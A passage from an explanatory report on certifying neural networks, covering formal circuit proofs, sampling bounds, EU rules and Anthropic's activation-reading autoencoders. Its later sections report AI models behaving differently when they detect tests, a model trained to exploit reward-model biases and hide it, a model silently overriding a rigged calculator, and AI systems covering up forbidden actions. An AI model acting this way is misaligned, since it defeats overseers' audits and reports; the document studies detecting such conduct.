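A sufficient reason doesn't show how the network gets from the features to the answer. If a network called every car "low drag", the empty set would be a sufficient reason. The proof also holds only up to the distance ε, and it shows that the answer is stable, not that it is right. If larger mirrors did push a car into the high-drag class, the proof about *m* would show that the network is wrong about it.

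### Circuits with proofs

The same solvers can check claims about a network's internal parts. To test whether a circuit produces some behaviour, researchers usually fix everything outside it at zero or an average activation and compare its outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that the outputs agree within a tolerance for every input in a small region around each sample. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a solver to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. A program then removes parts from the circuit as long as the solver can rule out such a difference.

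| Images | Circuits from sampling that held throughout the region | Parts in a circuit from sampling | Parts in a proved circuit | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway views) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

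All of the proved circuits held, as the way the program built them guaranteed. The experiment's new findings are how often the ordinary circuits failed and how few extra parts it took to prevent this. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, so requiring proofs increased the running time far more than the circuit size.

What replaces the missing parts also matters. Hadad and colleagues let those parts take any activations they could have for inputs in the region. Only 33 to 63% of the circuits that researchers would have accepted using zeros or averages passed this test.

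They also found that the usual check for unnecessary parts in a circuit, which removes one part at a time, can miss some. Suppose that three parts return *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁ again, and that the network combines them by exclusive-or. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so the answer is *x*₂. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so all three look necessary, but removing both copies of *x*₁ together leaves the answer unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under a stricter definition of a working circuit, which combines their two tests and adds some conditions on the regions. Under that definition, their program ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed, although a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

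A proof that a circuit matches the network doesn't make the circuit intelligible. Even if a circuit of 30 filters provably matches the network on inputs near one image of a traffic sign, nobody may be able to describe what the filters do, and another sign may need a different circuit.

### How large a network solvers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between solvers. Researchers propose the benchmarks and the competing teams vote on them. In 2026, solvers attempted networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a solver that runs out of time proves nothing. A collision-avoidance benchmark used networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. One benchmark of vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, used networks with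 only about 70,000 parameters.

The drag network has 2.49 million parameters, which is within the contest's range. But its input is a mesh with many points, and a proof that allowed all of them to move would probably be much harder than one about a few measurements. An engineer would do better to describe the permitted changes with two or three numbers, such as tail length and window slope.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the solver that produces it. The contest penalises errors heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for a wrong one. An AI coding assistant, directed by two researchers, largely built the second-placed solver over two months. Many solvers also model the network with exact arithmetic, whereas the computer that runs it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that the verdict can depend on such details for inputs extremely close to a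 decision boundary.

### A bound from random swaps

Estimating a score from a random sample gives up certainty, but it works for networks far too large for any solver. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July, applies this to interventions. The evaluator first has to state where the inputs come from (a distribution 𝒟), how to choose the interventions (a distribution Π), and how to score each trial from 0 to 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over everything that could have been drawn:

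$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here *X* is an input, *I* is an intervention and *Y* is the score. Suppose *Y* is 1 when the network's output after a swap matches the one a simple algorithm predicts, and 0 otherwise. Then θ is the interchange intervention accuracy over all possible swaps, not just the tested ones.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent trials is likely to be from θ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

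$$|\hat\theta_n-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the evaluator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.02^2}=\frac{3.689}{0.0008}\approx 4{,}612$$

swaps. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs exist. Each swap requires at least two runs, one on the source and one on the altered base, so the test would take the drag network about 45 minutes. Halving the error to 0.01 would take four times as many swaps.

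### Looking at the results early

The formula assumes that the evaluator chooses *n* in advance and checks the score once. Researchers often check after 100 swaps, again after 500, and stop when the score seems good enough. Each check is another opportunity for the average to exceed the target by chance, so the probability of a false claim rises above 5%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however often anyone looks. A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted 5% among all possible sample sizes, giving look *n* a share of

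$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to δ even if the looks continue indefinitely, but they make the interval wider. After 4,612 swaps the margin is about 0.048 instead of 0.02, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 31,000 swaps.

Asiaee reduces the number of scores needed with a method based on betting. For each possible value of θ, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the scores will average something else. If that value is the true one, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever has £20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject any value whose gambler reaches £20. When the scores vary little, the gamblers betting against wrong values reach £20 quickly, so the interval of remaining values shrinks much faster than Hoeffding's.

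An evaluator who chooses some interventions more often to find failures has to give those results less weight, or the average will describe the wrong population. Testing 100 circuits and reporting the best also requires a correction, because each test is another chance to get a good result by luck. The simplest correction is to allow each circuit only a hundredth of the 5% chance of error.

### Digits and names

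Asiaee first tested simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The simplified versions keep 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in the layer under study. Each trial swapped some of the retained units' activations between two images, in both the original and a simplified network, and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer.

The result depended heavily on how many units were swapped. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units agreed with the original about 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,141. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%. A claim that a network is 99% faithful therefore means little unless the evaluator also states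 which interventions the figure covers.

The other test used GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Asiaee altered the prompt so that the model lost its preference for the right name, restored the activations of a few attention heads from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads, out of 144 in the model, recovered 96 to 97% on average, so the other ten heads in the largest circuit add little by this measure. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% with the betting method took 357 trials for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit.

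An average can't rule out rare failures. Even if all 4,612 swaps succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.065% at 95% confidence. To show by sampling alone that failures occur less than once in a million trials, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. The bound also stops applying when the inputs change. A manufacturer who tested only last year's saloons would have no guarantee for this year's vans.

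More trials also can't fix an explanation of the wrong kind. Asiaee says the method estimates a score reliably but doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing. If a flexible alignment map makes a false algorithm succeed on 99% of swaps, extra swaps will only narrow the interval around 99%. The false "carry" in Llama-3.1-8B could have been certified this way, and only a different kind of experiment showed that it was false.

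## Certifying and auditing systems that stay partly opaque

Most systems that people want to certify are too large for the proofs described above, and a statistical bound covers only cases like those in its sample. Certifiers therefore rely mainly on tests, documents and inspections. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether certifiers also need to know how a system works.

### Whether reliability is enough

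The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London also thinks medical theories are often too shaky to rely on. For example, patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress such beats. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial from the 1980s found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

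Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a similar view of computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They hold that people can justifiably trust a simulation's results if it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from verification and validation, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement, without anyone having to follow the calculation step by step.

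An engineer could collect the same evidence for the drag network, but it would support the network over a narrower range. A conventional airflow simulation solves equations that physicists have tested since the nineteenth century, which is a reason to trust it on a new shape, while the drag network's predictions are based only on the cars it was trained on.

Vinuesa and colleagues want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They argue that performance tests alone leave people unsure where a model stops working, how it fails, what biases it has and who is liable. Investigators can usually trace an aircraft crash to its cause, and Vinuesa and colleagues want the same to be possible for AI failures. They would keep performance tests and add explanations, though they accept that a perfect model would need no explanation. The disagreement is therefore about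 whether good testing leaves a gap that explanations can fill.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model consisted of readable rules, and one rule implied that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the pattern would have held for them too. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and they couldn't check.

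London's side can rightly reply that the researchers tested the wrong thing, and that a trial in which the model decided who went home would have revealed the problem. But patients might have died in that trial, whereas reading the rule put no one at risk. The explanation was useful here because it showed what to test.

Testing is also a poor way to rule out very rare failures. Under aviation rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. For ordinary software, aviation authorities instead require developers to document what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and show that the tests exercise all of the code. Nobody can trace the parameters of a neural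 network to requirements in this way.

### Testing the three pillars

Vinuesa and colleagues suggest basing certification on three things: checks against known physics, stress tests of explanations, and the use of inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. They don't set a pass mark for any of the three. The drag network shows which faults each might detect and how a bad model could still pass.

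**Checks against physics.** Suppose a version of the network predicts the pressure on each patch of a car as well as the total drag. At 30 metres per second, the pressure averages 100 pascals above that of the surrounding air at the front of the car and 60 below it at the back. With a frontal area of two square metres, the force is (100 + 60) × 2 = 320 newtons. If the network predicted these pressures but a force of 400 newtons, the engineer would know that something was wrong. But a network that predicted 60 pascals above at the front and 100 below at the back would also give 320 newtons and pass, and an engineer who trusted it would work on the wrong end of the car.

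Checking explanations against known structures can also count against a good model. In the turbulence studies, SHAP marked some regions that match no classical structure but turned out to share a physical property. An inspector who accepted only known structures would have treated these regions as errors.

In a stress test, engineers move the inputs away from the training data and track changes in the explanations as well as the errors. If a model's drag estimates start to depend on door handles as the cars get taller, that is a warning even while the estimates are still accurate. Vinuesa and colleagues expect such tests to reveal failures long before performance scores do.

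However, a bad model can have a perfectly stable explanation. The hospital readmission model uses the scanner artefact in the same way everywhere, so its explanation doesn't change at hospital C, where its predictions fail. A good explanation may also have to change. In the earlier car example, lengthening the tail lowers the drag estimate up to 25 cm and raises it after that, so a correct explanation has to change sign at that length. Engineers therefore need to know how the explanation should change, which a stability score doesn't measure.

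**Inconsistent explanations.** In the earlier training set, cars with long tails also have slim mirrors. One network subtracts 0.02 from its estimate for the long tail, and another subtracts 0.02 for the slim mirrors. Their estimates agree on all the training cars, but their attributions differ. From the attributions, the engineer can tell that the estimates will differ by 0.02 on cars with slim mirrors and short tails. Comparing estimates on the training cars would not have revealed this, so this pillar can add something that ordinary tests miss.

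Comparing networks to find errors fails if they all make the same mistake. If mirrors are easier to learn than tails, ten networks might all use the mirrors and agree completely. Disagreement can also come from the explanation tools. For example, several tools gave different accounts of how one model read an electrocardiogram. A certifier would still need to know how much risk of error a given level of disagreement indicates.

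To measure what the pillars add, researchers could plant known faults in some networks and see whether inspectors find more of them with explanations than without. Anthropic has run this kind of test on a language model.

### What European rules require

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", documented evidence that the data represent the conditions of use, that training was properly controlled, and that the model works on new data and tolerates small disturbances.

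The paper also calls for explainability, which means giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results. Pilots need this during a flight, while developers, certifiers and accident investigators need it before or after. EASA expects some "black boxes" to stay too opaque, and in those cases it asks for other measures to reduce the remaining risk. In November 2025, it published a formal proposal to turn this approach into detailed specifications and took comments until February 2026.

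The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its main explanation duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring:

- Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.
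- Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes the general logic of the system and its main design choices.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in many regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so the dates in any amended text may differ. The Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. Separately, providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had to document their models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks.

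None of these rules requires anyone to know a network's internal mechanisms. EASA comes closest, because it wants certifiers and investigators to have information about how a system produces its results, but it accepts other safeguards where that information is insufficient. Under the AI Act, a bank could probably explain a refused loan by listing the main factors and describing the model's part in the decision. The Act sets no test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model, so the bank could give a plausible but wrong account without knowing it.

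In February 2025, the EU's top court took a similar approach to an older law, the EU's data-protection rules. In a credit-scoring case, it held that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. It suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which the company can work out from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

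### Turning activations into text

A language model's past performance is a weaker guide to its future behaviour if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, and that a model which detects a test may appear safer or less safe than it is. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

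Inspectors would therefore like to know whether a model's activations represent the situation as a test, even when its written output doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses for this. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector **h** and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the copied model, receives the text and produces a vector **ĥ**. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild **h**, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild it more accurately. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

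$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation vector. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.2, the score is 0.6.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages and guess what a language model would attend to at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

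The texts have helped Anthropic find the causes of odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

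In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and a separate method that traces how internal features influence each other supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports how often the autoencoders' texts showed signs that Claude was representing its situation as a test. They did so 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, although Claude's written output never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

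These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They read the activations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 resulting texts mentioned a test. If one text in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the figures don't measure how strongly the model represents being tested, and recommend them only for comparisons. As expected, rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the figures, adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised them, and subtracting it lowered them.

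The method is too slow to use on every activation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each one, so covering a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating five million tokens. Inspectors have to choose which parts to read and may miss something important.

### Searching for a hidden motive

To test whether the method helps with audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

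An AI agent then had to discover why the model behaved oddly. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. According to Anthropic, agents with the new tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without the tool, even when they had other interpretability tools.

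This is good evidence that the tool helps, because the researchers knew the right answer and compared agents with and without the tool. But the success rate is still far too low for a clean audit to mean much. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden motive, and an audit finds it 15% of the time with no false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a hidden motive only from 10% to about 8.6%. Ten independent audits would find the motive at least once about 80% of the time, but repeated audits of the same model may well miss it for the same reason.

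The experiment also has limits. The tool helped agents find what connected the odd behaviours, but it did not help them find significantly more of those behaviours. Its output mentioned reward models when the researchers applied it just before the middle of the network, but not two-thirds of the way through. Agents who could search the model's initial training documents often found the invented study almost at once, and the tool gave them no further advantage. A company could search its own model's training data in this way, but an outside auditor usually couldn't. A search also wouldn't help if no particular documents had caused the motive.

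### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

The verbaliser often generates false information. One text about a rhyming poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation, though it was not in the poem. Inspectors can catch such errors by comparing the text with the input. Claims about the model's reasoning may be just as wrong, but inspectors can't check them this way.

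*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims made by the verbaliser Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6 about the input's general theme fit the input, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the input are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the verbaliser's texts for recurring themes.

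A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate, even though the reconstructor sees only the text. The score compares only the original and reconstructed vectors, so any text can score well if the reconstructor has learned to turn it into the right vector. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "this car is red" for every car with a long tail, and the reconstructor had learned to turn "red" into the activations for a long tail. The reconstruction could be perfect even if none of the cars were red.

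Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the verbaliser was probably not encoding information in its exact choice of words. But the false statement about red cars would pass these tests, because it means the same in French and the reconstructor could still use it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from a summer 2026 research training programme, tested this problem with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one verbaliser in the usual way and gave another false statements about the passages, written by Claude, as its starting examples. They then trained both on reconstruction and had another model check the verbalisers' claims against the original passages.

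| Starting examples | Score before training on reconstruction | Score afterwards | True claims before | True claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second verbaliser ended with almost the same score, although over 99% of its claims were false. The first verbaliser's share of true claims fell while its reconstruction improved. Training on reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably make the texts more accurate.

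Training removes words that carry no information. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting example, training quickly eliminated the sentence because it took up space and was the same for every input. A false statement can survive if it varies with the input in a way that the reconstructor can use.

This may be partly because even the false texts usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A verbaliser trained only on the parts of the examples about the end of the passage scored 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the score, whether or not the rest of the text is true.

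The experiment used a small model and relatively little data, and the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. But that verbaliser has a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so the score isn't a good guide to accuracy when comparing models either. The experiment also checked claims about the passages, not about what the model computed.

Interventions are better evidence for a particular claim. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's text suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the text with a mouse and changed related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half of the time, usually making the line end in "mouse" or "house". The result supports the claim about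 the planned rhyme, but an auditor would have to repeat such a test for every claim that mattered.

### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their own and others' progress towards that goal had disappointed them. Existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting over many steps in complicated environments. Because models had become more capable, researchers could also study some safety problems directly instead of preparing for them in theory.

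*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a shift to choosing a practical problem, defining a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it detected them. Researchers at Anthropic measured how the model's activations differed between a prompt that described a test and one that described a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations. This reduced the signs of test awareness enough to make the tests informative again, without reverse-engineering the model.

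Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team found them useful for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. He prefers combining several methods that each add some confidence.

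Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim to explain networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that companies already need to investigate serious misbehaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more.

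The two laboratories have moved, mostly for practical reasons, towards explaining what matters for a task, as Vinuesa and colleagues recommend. Neither has shown that partial explanations are enough to certify a model, and Cammarata's more hopeful view of neurons doesn't settle whether they are.

Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit two Claude models before release, but it tries to confirm the findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.
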